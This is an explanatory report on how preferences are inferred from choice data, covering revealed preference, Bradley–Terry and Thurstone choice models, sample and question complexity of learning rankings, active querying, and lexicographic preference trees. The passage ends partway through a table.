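# Learning human preferences from choice data: how ranked and conditional preferences are inferred, and what can go wrong

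## What does it mean to learn a preference from choices?

Preference learning means inferring what a person prefers from what they choose. A learner, usually a computer program, receives a record of the person's choices and produces a model that ranks options, including options the person has never compared. Economists have worked on the problem since the 1930s, mainly to infer consumers' tastes from their purchases at given prices. Online shops use preference learning to decide which products to show a visitor, and AI developers train language models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better.

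### Choice, preference and welfare

A choice is an observable act, such as a customer buying a black desktop computer. A preference is a ranking that the learner attributes to the customer but that nobody observes directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this agent prefers X to Y". Welfare is what is good for the customer, regardless of how she ranks it.

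What a person chooses, what she prefers and what is good for her can differ in ordinary ways. The customer may have bought the black desktop because the yellow laptop she wanted was out of stock. Or she may get the yellow laptop and find that carrying it hurts her back for years. Her preferences may also have little to do with her own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, points out that preferences also reflect concern for other people, views about justice and commitments to traditions. A ranking that accounts for all her choices is therefore a poor measure of her welfare, and a ranking of what is good for her will not predict all her choices. Fumagalli's *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* quotes a condition for treating people's preferences as reliable indicators of what is good for them, which is that they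 are good judges of it. A record of choices cannot show whether people meet that condition, so inferring welfare from preferences requires other evidence.

Philosophers and economists also disagree about what a preference is. Behaviourists think it is a summary of a pattern of choices. Mentalists, such as the philosopher Daniel Hausman, think it is a state of mind that leads to choices in combination with beliefs. They point out that people have preferences between things they cannot choose between, such as the prizes in a lottery. The answer determines what counts as a mistake in a learned model. A model that reproduces every choice a person would make can still misdescribe what they want if a preference is a state of mind, but not if it is only a summary of choices. In practice, research on preference learning is closer to the mentalist view, because it usually posits a true ranking behind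 the choices and measures the learner's error against that ranking.

### Revealed preference

Early theories of consumer choice explained purchases by the pleasure that goods gave. In *The Road to Rationalization*, Hands traces how economists of the 1930s and 1940s dropped the measurement of pleasure and kept only a ranking of better and worse. In 1938, Paul Samuelson went further, hoping to build the theory of consumer behaviour on choices alone and free it "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in the economist Isaac's course notes). By 1947 he accepted that the utility-based and choice-based approaches could complement each other.

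Under Samuelson's idea of revealed preference, someone who chooses A when B is available reveals a preference for A over B. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, set out a test of this idea, the weak axiom of revealed preference: if a shopper's choices reveal a preference for A over B on one occasion, they should not reveal a preference for B over A on another. Suppose coffee costs 2 and tea costs 1, and a shopper spends 5 on two coffees and one tea. She could have bought one coffee and two teas for 4, but didn't. The next day coffee costs 1 and tea costs 2, and she spends 5 on one coffee and two teas when two coffees and one tea would have cost 4. No single ranking without ties can produce both purchases.

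Hendrik Houthakker extended the test in 1950 to longer circles (A over B, B over C, C over A). In 1967 Sydney Afriat studied the realistic case in which a researcher sees only a finite number of purchases. He proved that some utility function, a numerical scoring of the options, fits the purchases exactly when they pass a slightly relaxed version of Houthakker's test. Demuynck and Hjertstrand note that, under his theorem, if any utility function fits (setting aside those on which the shopper is fully sated), then so does one that is continuous, always rises with quantity and shows diminishing returns. Purchases at ordinary prices therefore cannot show whether the shopper's tastes have those properties. This was an early sign that different preferences can explain the same choices.

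To infer that someone prefers A to B because she chose A when B was available, we must assume that she knew B was available and that she chose the option she ranks highest, rather than, say, the most convenient one. We must also assume that her ranking stays the same from one occasion to the next, whatever else is on the menu. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a polite dinner guest. When offered the last apple in the bowl or nothing, she takes nothing, but when offered an apple, an orange or nothing, she takes the apple. Both choices make sense, but no fixed ranking of "apple" and "nothing" can explain both.

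### Rankings, utility functions and reward models

Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues describe a computer buyer in *Learning conditionally lexicographic preference relations*. Each computer has three attributes: type (laptop or desktop), colour (yellow or black) and disc drive (a DVD writer or a read-only drive). An outcome assigns a value to every attribute, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 outcomes. The buyer cares most about type and prefers a laptop. Among laptops, she cares next about colour and prefers yellow, because she does not want to turn up at a meeting with the usual black one. Among desktops, she cares next about the drive and then about colour, where she prefers black. She always prefers a DVD writer to a read-only drive.

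A preference relation is a record of which outcomes a chooser prefers to which. Hers is a linear order, or ranking, which means that it decides every pair and never runs in a circle. From best to worst it goes:

1. yellow laptop with writer
2. yellow laptop with reader
3. black laptop with writer
4. black laptop with reader
5. black desktop with writer
6. yellow desktop with writer
7. black desktop with reader
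8. yellow desktop with reader

Modelling preferences as a linear order rules out ties, which is partly a convenience. A choice of A over B shows only that the person finds A at least as good as B, since someone who is indifferent still has to pick one. Booth and colleagues assume that the buyer can always choose and that her choice reflects a strict preference. They add that allowing for indifference would mostly complicate the notation.

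A partial order leaves some pairs unranked. Suppose a learner knows only that the buyer prefers a writer to a reader when type and colour are the same. This ranks 4 of the 28 pairs of computers, and 2,520 complete rankings are consistent with it.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The eight computers could be scored from 8 down to 1, or with any other numbers in the same order. The distance between two scores therefore has no meaning unless further evidence, such as choices between gambles, gives it one.

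A reward model is a learned function that scores the outputs or behaviour of an AI system. Developers usually fit it to human comparisons because, as Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, people cannot put a meaningful number on a paragraph of text but can reliably tell which of two responses is better. A reward model might give one summary of an article a score of 1.5 and another 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual basis for fitting such scores, this gap of 1 means that people pick the first summary about 73% of the time. The size of the gap therefore matters, unlike in a utility function that records only an order.

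There are 8! = 40,320 ways to rank eight computers, which a program can search easily. But a car could plausibly have twenty two-valued attributes, which give 1,048,576 outcomes and about 550 billion pairs. The learner can skip many of these pairs, because preferring A to B and B to C implies preferring A to C, but a few dozen answers from the chooser still leave almost the whole ranking undetermined.

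So the learner has to assume some structure. It might assume that the buyer ranks the attributes in one order of importance and has one favourite value for each, whatever the values of the others. With three attributes, that reduces the 40,320 possible rankings to 3! × 2³ = 48. It also rules out the buyer just described, whose favourite colour depends on the type of computer. A learner that must always return a ranking will return one of the 48 for this buyer, even though none of them is correct.

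### Forms of choice data

The simplest form of choice data is the pairwise comparison, in which a person chooses between two outcomes. A choice from a larger menu gives several comparisons at once. If a buyer picks one of five computers, we learn that she preferred it to each of the other four, but not how she ranks those four.

Purchase records are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues (2022), in *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences*, study sales histories of the kind a car manufacturer keeps, which list what customers bought but not what they turned down. They note that a sold item may not be the buyer's favourite, since the range of options may have overwhelmed her, an advertisement may have swayed her, or the item she wanted may have been unavailable. They therefore replace the revealed-preference assumption with a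 weaker one, that items higher in the ranking sell more often. If red cars outnumber yellow ones in the history, the learner tends to rank red above yellow. This inference is reasonable but can be wrong, because a colour also sells more when dealers stock more of it. The method also learns a single ranking from a whole population of buyers.

A learner can also question the chooser directly, selecting the questions whose answers would settle the most comparisons. Suppose it has already inferred that the buyer's least favourite laptop is the black one with a reader, and that her favourite desktop is the black one with a writer. If she is asked to compare those two and chooses the laptop, she must prefer every laptop to every desktop, so one answer settles all 16 laptop-desktop pairs. However, this method requires her to be available to answer, and she may be choosing between computers she has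 no intention of buying.

### How much data and how much computing

*Recovering utility* (2023) treats learning preferences as a classification problem. A preference sorts each pair of options into one of two classes, "the first is at least as good" or "the second is better", and the learner looks for a classifier that sorts pairs as the chooser does. This allows the use of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a standard framework in machine learning theory. The learner sees the chooser's answers to randomly drawn comparisons and returns a model. The model is approximately correct if it errs on at most a small share, say 5%, of further comparisons drawn in the same way. The name includes "probably" because an unlucky draw can mislead the learner, so it is only required to succeed with a stated probability, say 95%. The sample complexity is the number of examples the learner needs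 to meet both targets.

A limited number of comparisons can be enough to rule out inaccurate models. A model that errs on more than 5% of comparisons matches the chooser's answer to a random comparison with probability below 0.95, and her answers to m random comparisons with probability below 0.95ᵐ. If the learner is choosing among K models, the chance that any such inaccurate model matches all m answers is at most K × 0.95ᵐ. Reducing this chance to 5% takes roughly 20 × (ln K + 3) comparisons. With twenty attributes and a single order of importance among them, K is 20! × 2²⁰, and about 1,200 comparisons suffice. For unrestricted rankings of the same million outcomes, the formula gives about 270 million. Both figures assume that the chooser's own ranking is among the K models and that she makes no mistakes in her answers.

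Counting the models in a class is a crude measure of its flexibility, because many of them may give nearly the same answers and some classes are infinite. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is a more direct measure. It is the size of the largest set of comparisons for which every possible pattern of answers fits some model in the class. With three computers A, B and C, the comparisons A against B and B against C have four possible patterns of answers, and each fits some ranking: ABC, ACB, BAC or CBA. Adding A against C gives eight patterns, but two of them are circular (A over B, B over C, C over A, and the reverse) and fit no ranking. The VC dimension of rankings of three outcomes is therefore 2. Booth and colleagues apply the same argument to n two-valued attributes, which give 2ⁿ outcomes. Any 2ⁿ comparisons among these outcomes must contain a loop, and circular answers around that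 loop fit no ranking, so the VC dimension of any class of rankings is below 2ⁿ.

A learner can generalise only where the class of preferences makes some answers constrain others. In the set of two comparisons, a learner who knows that the buyer prefers A to B still can't infer the preference between B and C. In the set of three, two answers can settle the third. A class with a high VC dimension has large sets of comparisons with no such constraints, and the learner may have to see most of them. Noise makes this worse. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) warns that when the class of preferences is very rich, a learner may mistake the noise in someone's choices for part of her true preference.

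A learner with enough data can still fail because it lacks computing time. Fargier and colleagues ask separately how many examples make a good approximation probable and how long it takes to compute the model that fits them best. One problem can be easy when the other is hard. For example, a learner that allows any ranking of a million outcomes will lack data, but computing a ranking that fits the comparisons is easy if they contain no cycle. A program writes down an outcome that no remaining outcome beats, removes it from the list, and repeats.

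Demuynck and Hjertstrand report a case with the opposite difficulty, where the purchase data already exist but are hard to analyze. Fast methods exist for checking whether a set of purchases fits any utility function at all. But economists often want to know whether the purchases fit a utility function in which the trade-offs within one group of goods, such as food, do not depend on how much the household buys of everything else. That problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large data set, and collecting more data makes the calculation longer.

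## How many comparisons does it take to learn a ranking?

The buyer's eight computers form 28 pairs, but a learner that chooses its questions well can rank them all with at most 16 answers. Research on this problem usually ignores attributes and treats the outcomes as N separate items. The learner can then infer a preference it hasn't asked about only through transitivity. For example, if the buyer prefers A to B and B to C, the learner can infer that the buyer prefers A to C.

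### A chooser who never errs

Suppose first that the chooser has a fixed ranking of N items and always answers according to it. At the start, N! rankings are possible. Asking whether A ranks above B splits them into two groups, and the larger contains at least half. In the worst case, every answer leaves the larger group, so at least N!/2ᵐ rankings remain after m questions. The learner must narrow these to one, so 2ᵐ must be at least N!, and m at least log₂(N!). Four items have 24 rankings, and four answers can distinguish only 16, so the learner needs five questions. Ten items have 3,628,800 rankings and need 22 questions, because 2²¹ is about 2.1 million and 2²² is about 4.2 million.

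A simple method called binary insertion comes close to this bound. The learner keeps a sorted list and adds one item at a time. It compares the new item with the one in the middle of the list, then with the middle of whichever half the new item belongs in, and repeats this until only one place is left. With four items, ordering the first two takes one comparison. The third item has three possible places and takes up to two comparisons, and the fourth has four possible places and also takes two. The total is at most five, which is the fewest any method can guarantee.

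| Items | Lower bound, log₂(N!) rounded up | Binary insertion, worst case | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 8 | 16 | 17 | 28 |
| 10 | 22 | 25 | 45 |
| 100 | 525 | 573 | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 8,530 | 8,977 | 499,500 |

Binary insertion wastes a little because placing a fifth item can take three questions, which is enough to distinguish eight places when there are only five. The Ford–Johnson algorithm of 1959 inserts items in an order that avoids most of this waste. Stober and Weiß (2022), in *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements*, note that it meets the lower bound for every N up to 11, so 22 questions are enough for ten items. For more items, the bound can be slightly too low. Their computer search proved that 16 items take 46 comparisons, although the bound is 45.

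The lower bound grows roughly as N log₂ N, far more slowly than the number of pairs, but it is still impractical for the car with twenty two-valued attributes. Ranking the car's million or so outcomes takes at least 19 million questions, and someone answering one every five seconds without a break would need about three years.

Sorting also requires the learner to choose each question based on earlier answers. If two items are next to each other in the ranking, only a direct comparison can reveal their order, because there is no item between them from which to infer it by transitivity. A learner that must fix its questions in advance doesn't know which items are neighbours, so to be sure of ranking ten items it has to ask about all 45 pairs. Even 40 pairs chosen at random include all nine pairs of neighbours only 31% of the time.

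### The VC dimension of rankings

A learner that sees only random comparisons should therefore settle for an approximately correct ranking. The number of comparisons it needs depends on the VC dimension, which is exactly N − 1 for rankings of N items, or 2 for the three computers.

We can see why by drawing each item as a point and each comparison in the set as a line between two points. At first the N points are N separate pieces. Each line either joins two pieces or connects two points in the same piece, which closes a cycle. At most N − 1 lines can join pieces, because then only one piece is left, so any set of N comparisons contains a cycle. No ranking fits answers in which each item in the cycle is preferred to the next, so rankings cannot produce every combination of answers to a set that contains a cycle.

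If the set contains no cycle, every pattern of answers fits some ranking. For any pattern, a path can start at any item and move to one that beats it, then to one that beats that, and so on. Without cycles, the path never returns to an item it has visited, so it ends at an item that nothing beats. Listing that item first, removing it and repeating gives a ranking that agrees with every answer. Some sets of N − 1 comparisons have no cycle, such as those that compare one item with each of the others, which completes the proof. Ailon (2010), in *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences*, gives the half of the argument about cycles, and *Semantic Sort* (2013) gives both halves.

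By the standard theory, if the chooser makes no errors, the number of random comparisons needed to reach a fixed share of wrongly ordered pairs then grows in proportion to N. But a ranking with a small share of wrong pairs can still put items far from their correct positions. With 1,000 items, 5% of the pairs is about 25,000. A ranking with that many pairs in the wrong order places the average item between 25 and 50 positions from where it belongs, by an inequality of Diaconis and Graham that Ailon uses. To keep the average item within a few positions, the VC guarantee requires about as many comparisons as there are pairs.

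Ailon also shows that a learner that chooses its questions can do much better, even if the chooser sometimes contradicts herself. For N items, his method asks about N times a power of log N questions and uses the answers to divide the items into ordered blocks. Some ranking that keeps the blocks in this order contradicts the chooser's answers only slightly more often than the best possible ranking does, for example 101 times instead of 100. The method makes no assumption about why she contradicts herself.

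### Models of a chooser who errs

Most methods for inconsistent choosers do make such an assumption. They treat each answer as random, with probabilities that depend on hidden scores. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the first of these models in 1927. In his model, each item has a fixed quality, but a person's impression of it varies from moment to moment, and she picks whichever item makes the better impression. In the usual version, the variation follows a normal distribution, so she picks A over B with probability Φ((s_A − s_B)/σ), where s_A and s_B are the qualities, σ measures the variation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

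Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's model of 1952 uses the logistic function instead:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)) = w_A / (w_A + w_B), where w = eˢ.

An item with three times the weight of another wins three comparisons out of four. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce extended the rule to larger menus, where the probability of choosing an item is its weight divided by the total weight of the menu. The Plackett–Luce model applies Luce's rule repeatedly to produce a whole ranking. The chooser picks a first item, then a second from those that remain, and so on. If A, B and C have scores 2, 1 and 0, A comes first with probability 67%, and B then beats C with probability 73%. The ranking ABC therefore appears only 49% of the time, although it is the most likely one.

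Under Luce's rule, the odds of choosing one item over another equal the ratio of their weights, whatever other items are available. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and cases where it looks wrong are easy to find. Suppose a buyer chooses a yellow laptop and a black desktop equally often, and the shop then adds a second, identical yellow laptop. The two laptops would presumably split the first one's half of the choices. Luce's rule instead gives each of the three computers a third, so adding the duplicate laptop reduces the desktop's share.

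The Bradley–Terry model also implies that the results for two pairs determine the result for a third. If A beats B 73% of the time, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, and the gap in scores is 1. If B also beats C 73% of the time, the gap between A and C must be 2. The odds multiply to about 7.4 to 1, so A must beat C 88% of the time. Thurstone's model gives almost the same figure, 89%, but the two models differ more when choices are lopsided. If A beats B and B beats C 95% of the time, C beats A about once in 360 comparisons under Bradley–Terry and about once in 2,000 under Thurstone. A chooser can have a definite ranking and fit neither model. For instance, someone who picks the lower-ranked item on 27% of questions, however different the items are, picks A over C only 73% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry scores fitted to her choices depend on which pairs she compared.

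Learners usually fit these models by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the recorded answers most probable. Suppose that in 100 comparisons of each pair, A beats B 73 times, B beats C 73 times and A beats C 80 times. No Bradley–Terry scores reproduce all three shares. The best-fitting scores put A about 0.82 above B and B about 0.82 above C, which gives 69%, 69% and 84%. With these scores, each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number, which is 153 for A.

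Fitting the scores by maximum likelihood is computationally easy because it amounts to logistic regression, a standard statistical method. By contrast, finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers is NP-hard in general. Maximum likelihood can only recover differences between scores, because adding 5 to every score doesn't change any probability. It also requires a chain of comparisons linking every item to every other, because otherwise the scores of one group could shift relative to another without changing the fit. An item that has lost every comparison has no finite best-fitting score, because a lower score always fits slightly better.

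### Ranking from noisy answers

Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, model choices without scores. They assume that the chooser has a true ranking and answers any question correctly with probability at least ½ + γ, that her errors are independent, and that the learner can ask about each pair only once. No method can then recover the ranking exactly, because only one answer directly compares any two neighbours, and it may be wrong. But with high probability, the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers is close to the true one. The average item is off by a number of positions that does not grow with N, and the worst-placed item is off by at most a constant multiple of log N.

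About N log N well-chosen questions are enough to find a ranking this good, so errors raise the number of questions only by a constant factor, which grows as γ shrinks. Braverman and Mossel also show that the NP-hardness mostly disappears under their assumptions. Because no item is far from its place, a program can insert items one at a time and search only nearby rearrangements. But the program's running time is N raised to a power that grows as 1/γ⁴. For a chooser who is right 73% of the time, 1/γ⁴ is about 350, so the method is not practical.

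*Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting* (2017) analyses a faster method for a chooser whose error rate is the same for every pair. With m randomly drawn comparisons, the method places each of N items within about N²/m positions of its true place, up to logarithmic factors. Keeping all items within a few positions therefore takes on the order of N² random comparisons, compared with N log N if the learner chooses which pairs to compare.

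To learn how strongly the chooser prefers one item to another, the learner needs a model with scores. *Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) assumes the Bradley–Terry model and uses a random walk among the items to score them. The walk moves from item A to item B with a probability proportional to the share of their comparisons that B won. An item's score is the share of time the walk spends there. With unlimited data, the scores are proportional to the Bradley–Terry weights, w. This is because, when time is divided in proportion to the weights, moves from A to B are as frequent as moves from B to A (both are proportional to w_A × w_B/(w_A + w_B)), so the division of time stays the same.

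Negahban and colleagues prove that slightly more than N log N comparisons of random pairs make the relative error in the weights small when N is large. No method can work with far fewer random pairs, because some items would probably remain unconnected to the rest. This number is far below N², but the goal is more modest, since small errors in the weights can still put many items with similar weights in the wrong order. The proof also requires the number of comparisons to grow with the fifth power of b, the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, which is a factor of 100,000 when b = 10.

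In simulations the method needs far less data than this. With 400 items and b = 10, it was about as accurate as maximum likelihood. When items were ranked by their share of wins, the error never fell to zero, however often the simulation repeated each comparison, because an item's share of wins also depends on which opponents it faced. On results from the 2002 season of NASCAR, the American car racing series, Rank Centrality put two drivers who had entered only one race each in first and second place. Adding a few imaginary wins to both sides of each comparison remedies this weakness by pulling scores based on little evidence towards the middle.

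A learner that must choose all its comparisons in advance can still choose them well. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) studies a class of models that includes Thurstone's and Bradley–Terry, with scores limited to a known range. If the learner spreads m comparisons evenly over all pairs, the total squared error in the N scores is about N²/m in the worst case. Comparing one central item with each of the others does equally well, up to a constant factor. Comparing items in a chain, A with B, B with C and so on, gives an error of at least about N³/m, because errors accumulate from link to link. Two large groups connected by a single pair have the same problem, because only that pair shows how the groups compare.

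Shah and colleagues also compare pairwise choices with numerical ratings. The error shrinks at the same rate with both, apart from a constant factor, even though a rating might seem to carry much more information. Which is better depends on how noisy each kind of answer is.

Comparing every item with one central item works well only because of the model's assumptions. Suppose A beats both B and C, but beats B less often. Under Bradley–Terry, this shows that B beats C, even if nobody has compared them. If the chooser instead makes errors at the same rate for every pair, A beats both equally often, and the comparisons contain no information about B against C. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) proves more generally that, given unlimited repeats, a connected set of compared pairs is enough to recover the scores in models such as Bradley–Terry.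 It also proves that under the weaker assumptions of noisy sorting, a learner can fail even with unlimited repeats if it never compares the items in some large group with each other.

### Items in few dimensions

All these methods need at least about N questions, because they treat the items as unrelated. In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) instead assume that each item has a known position in a space of d dimensions, and that the chooser has an ideal point there and prefers items closer to it. Coffees, for example, might be positioned by strength and sweetness. If the chooser prefers one coffee to another, her ideal point is on that coffee's side of the line midway between them.

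This leaves far fewer possible rankings. A hundred items have about 10¹⁵⁸ rankings in general, but only about 12 million in two dimensions, so the lower bound drops from 525 questions to 24. Jamieson and Nowak's method takes the items in random order and queries a pair only if the earlier answers don't already determine its order. The average number of questions, with all possible rankings weighted equally, is proportional to d log N, but an unlucky arrangement of items can still require N − 1 questions.

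Even when a learner knows the items' positions, it must ask about most of the pairs to find the exact ranking if it picks them at random. With 100 items in two dimensions, asking about 3,500 of the 4,950 pairs gives it at most an even chance of finding that ranking. Jamieson and Nowak also offer a version of their method that tolerates some wrong answers, including errors that the chooser would repeat if asked again. It finds an approximately correct ranking of N items in d dimensions with about d log² N questions. The main risk is that the positions omit something the chooser cares about. If she also cares about the price of the coffee, there may be no ideal point for strength and sweetness that fits her choices.

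### The cost of near-ties

When a chooser likes two items almost equally, it takes many repeats to reveal which one she prefers. Suppose she has no preference between A and B, and her answers are independent. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages of random quantities, limits the chance that A wins a share of ½ + γ or more in m repeats to e^(−2mγ²). For γ = 0.05, this bound falls to 5% at about 600 repeats, which are therefore enough for a 55% share for A to rule out an even split with 95% confidence. A 73% share takes fewer than 30 repeats, and a 51% share takes about 15,000. If the learner did not specify in advance which item it was testing, the 55% share takes about 740 repeats instead of 600.

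Hoeffding's bound is conservative, and a more exact calculation reduces the 600 repeats to about 270. But a chooser whose true rate is 55% will fall below 55% in about half of such experiments. Detecting her preference with a 5% risk of error in each direction takes about 2,400 repeats under the same bound. One person can't give 600 independent answers to the same question, because she will remember her earlier ones. In practice the repeats come from many people, who may not share one preference.

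The learner can often leave near-ties unresolved, because choosing the slightly worse item does the chooser little harm. Negahban and colleagues use an error measure that reflects this, counting each wrongly ordered pair in proportion to the squared difference between the two items' weights.

### Choosing informative comparisons

A learner that always asks about the pair whose outcome is hardest to predict can also waste questions on near-ties. A prediction of 50% can mean either that the learner has little data on the two items or that it has enough to show they are equally good. In the second case, another answer adds almost no information.

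*Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (Defresne, Mandi and Guns, 2025) describes a system that helps people choose computer configurations or delivery routes. A user may care about both the duration of a route and its fuel consumption, and the system has to learn how she weighs them. It fits several Bradley–Terry models to her answers from different starting points and uses the variation in their scores for an option as a measure of uncertainty. To choose the next question, it sorts a prepared pool of options into clusters, picks two clusters at random and selects one option from each for the user to compare. Early on it favours options whose scores vary between models, and later those with high scores. Because the two options come from different clusters, the user is less likely to be indifferent between them. In tests on both tasks, the system needed fewer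 questions than earlier methods and found better solutions. It is designed to find one good option, which requires much less information than a full ranking.

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, apply a similar idea to reward models. They estimate the uncertainty in the network's final layer to work out how much the predicted chance of a win varies across plausible reward models. This variation is large for items the learner knows little about and small for known ties. Their method pairs a promising candidate with a rival chosen by balancing this uncertainty against a high estimated score. In a test that involved finding the minimum of a two-variable function from comparisons alone, its final error was 44% lower on average than that of preferential Bayesian optimisation, an established method.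 The average covers only five runs, and part of the advantage came from computing speed, since the older method managed only about 850 comparisons within the ten-hour limit. Giving equal weight to uncertainty and estimated score worked best.

Selecting the comparisons a model is least certain about does not always help. According to Cercola and colleagues, the original 2017 method for training reward models on human comparisons selected the pairs on which several models disagreed most, but its developers found that this worsened results on some tasks.

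## How are lexicographic preferences learned?

A person has a lexicographic preference if she compares options on the attribute that matters most to her and looks at the next attribute only when the options tie. Dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter, then the second, and so on. A lexicographic preference consists of an order of importance among the attributes and a preferred value for each one. A car with twenty attributes, each with two possible values, comes in about a million versions. If a buyer's preference is lexicographic, a learner can find her ranking of all these versions with about 80 questions, instead of the at least 19 million it would need if she could rank them in any order.

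### Lexicographic orders and utility functions

A simpler version of the computer buyer cares first about type, then about colour, then about the drive. She always prefers a laptop, the colour yellow and a writer drive. If a shop offers her a yellow laptop with a reader and a black laptop with a writer, the type is the same, so she picks the yellow one without considering the drive.

A utility function can reproduce her ranking by giving a computer 4 points for being a laptop, 2 for being yellow and 1 for having a writer. The yellow laptop with a reader scores 6 and the black laptop with a writer scores 5. These weights work because each is larger than the sum of all the smaller ones, so better values on less important attributes can't make up for a worse value on a more important one. As Schmitt and Martignon (2006) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies*, comparing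 the scores amounts to comparing two binary numbers, here 110 and 101. With twenty attributes, the largest weight is 524,288. George, Wilson and O'Sullivan (2024) report in *Towards Fast Algorithms for the Preference Consistency Problem Based on Hierarchical Models* that weights this uneven cause numerical difficulties for a standard solver even on small problems.

If two attributes can take any real value, no utility function can reproduce a lexicographic order over them. Kohli and Jedidi (2007), in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, trace this result back at least to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1954. Suppose a utility function represents the preferences of a buyer who cares first about battery life and then about storage. For each possible battery life, take two laptops that have it, one with more storage than the other. The one with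 more storage has higher utility, so there is a gap between the two utilities. Gaps for different battery lives can't overlap, because both laptops with the longer battery life must score higher than both with the shorter one. Each gap therefore contains a different fraction, which requires at least as many fractions as battery lives. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so the utility function cannot exist.

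A utility function can still represent the buyer's preferences over any finite list of laptops, so the result doesn't stop a learner from fitting one to data. It does draw attention to the buyer's odd willingness to give up any amount of storage for one more second of battery life. Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2021), in *A characterization of lexicographic preferences*, argue that refusing to trade off attributes is unreasonable mainly when the differences are marginal. The rule is more sensible for phones on sale, which usually differ noticeably in price or storage if they differ at all.

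In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a rule in which the chooser ignores small differences on the more important attribute. This rule can produce circular choices. Suppose a buyer picks the laptop with the longer battery life if the difference is more than an hour, and otherwise the cheaper one. The shop has laptops with 8 hours for $500, 8.6 hours for $600 and 9.2 hours for $700. She picks the $500 laptop over the $600 one and the $600 laptop over the $700 one, but the $700 laptop over the $500 one.

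### The greedy algorithm

Suppose the learner has a set of examples, each of which records that the chooser preferred one outcome to another. To find a lexicographic order that agrees with all of them, it can build the order from the top:

1. Look for an attribute and a preferred value that contradict no undecided example. If both outcomes in an example have the same value of the attribute, there is no contradiction.
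2. Put that attribute next in the order, and set aside the examples it decides, which are those where the outcomes differ on it.
3. Repeat with the remaining attributes and examples. If no attribute qualifies, report that no order fits.

This algorithm is called greedy because it picks any attribute that works at the current step and never revises the choice. If any order fits all the examples, the algorithm will still find one. Suppose a fitting order has attribute Y in fourth place, but the algorithm puts Y first. Moving Y to the front of that order gives another order that fits, because Y contradicts no example and the other attributes decide the examples that tie on Y as before. The same argument applies at each later step.

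Booth and colleagues run the algorithm on five choices by a computer buyer:

1. a yellow laptop with a writer over a black laptop with a writer
2. a black desktop with a writer over a yellow desktop with a writer
3. a yellow laptop with a reader over a black laptop with a reader
4. a black desktop with a reader over a yellow desktop with a reader
5. a black desktop with a writer over a yellow desktop with a reader

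The algorithm checks type first. Each example compares two computers of the same type, so no example contradicts a preference over type, and it can go first with either value preferred. Colour can't go next, because yellow is preferred in example 1 and black in example 2. The drive can, because it differs only in example 5, where the writer is preferred. Colour is then the only attribute left, and examples 1 and 2 still conflict, so the algorithm reports failure. No other order would have helped, since the computers in those two examples differ only in colour.

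The algorithm succeeds if the preferred colour may depend on the type. After type, it can choose colour, with yellow preferred for laptops and black for desktops. This decides all five examples, so when the algorithm adds the drive last, it picks the preferred value arbitrarily.

The resulting model fits every example but may still be badly wrong. The buyer from the start of this report, who prefers laptops and writers and puts the drive above colour when choosing a desktop, would make all five of these choices. But the examples contain no evidence that she prefers laptops to desktops, or that she prefers a writer when two computers are otherwise the same. If the learner guesses both of these wrong, its model misorders 21 of her 28 pairs. If it guesses both right, the model misorders only one pair, putting the black desktop with a reader above the yellow desktop with a writer.

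### LP-trees

To get that last pair right, the learner must also let the order of importance vary. Suppose the buyer makes three more choices. She picks a yellow laptop with a writer over a yellow laptop with a reader, a yellow laptop with a reader over a black one with a writer, and a yellow desktop with a writer over a black one with a reader. No single order of importance fits all eight choices, because she accepts a worse drive to get the better colour in a laptop but a worse colour to get the better drive in a desktop.

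A lexicographic preference tree (LP-tree) can represent a computer buyer who cares most about type, then ranks colour above the drive for laptops and the drive above colour for desktops. Each node has an attribute and a table ranking that attribute's values, and each attribute appears exactly once on every branch. Below a node, the tree either continues as a single branch or splits into one branch for each value of the attribute. To compare two outcomes, the learner starts at the top and follows the branch that matches both until it reaches an attribute on which they differ. The preferred outcome is the one whose value ranks higher in that node's table. The buyer's tree has type at the top and splits into a laptop branch, with colour above the drive, and a desktop branch, with the drive above colour.

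The preferred value of an attribute can depend only on more important attributes. Suppose colour were more important than the drive, but the buyer preferred yellow with a writer and black with a reader. The tree could not rank a yellow computer with a writer against a black one with a reader, because the preferred colour would be different for each drive.

Booth and colleagues divide LP-trees into six classes. The order of importance is either fixed (the same on every branch) or conditional. The preferred values are either known in advance, unknown but the same on every branch, or conditional. The table shows how many questions a learner needs to identify a tree with n two-valued attributes if it chooses the questions itself. In the formulas, g(n) is the sum of 2ᵏ × log₂(n − k) for k from 0 to n − 1.

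| Order of importance | Preferred values | Questions | Questions for n = 10 | VC dimension | Finding a tree that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Known | log₂(n!) | 22 | at most n | fast |
| Fixed | Same everywhere | n + log₂(n!) | 32 | n | fast |
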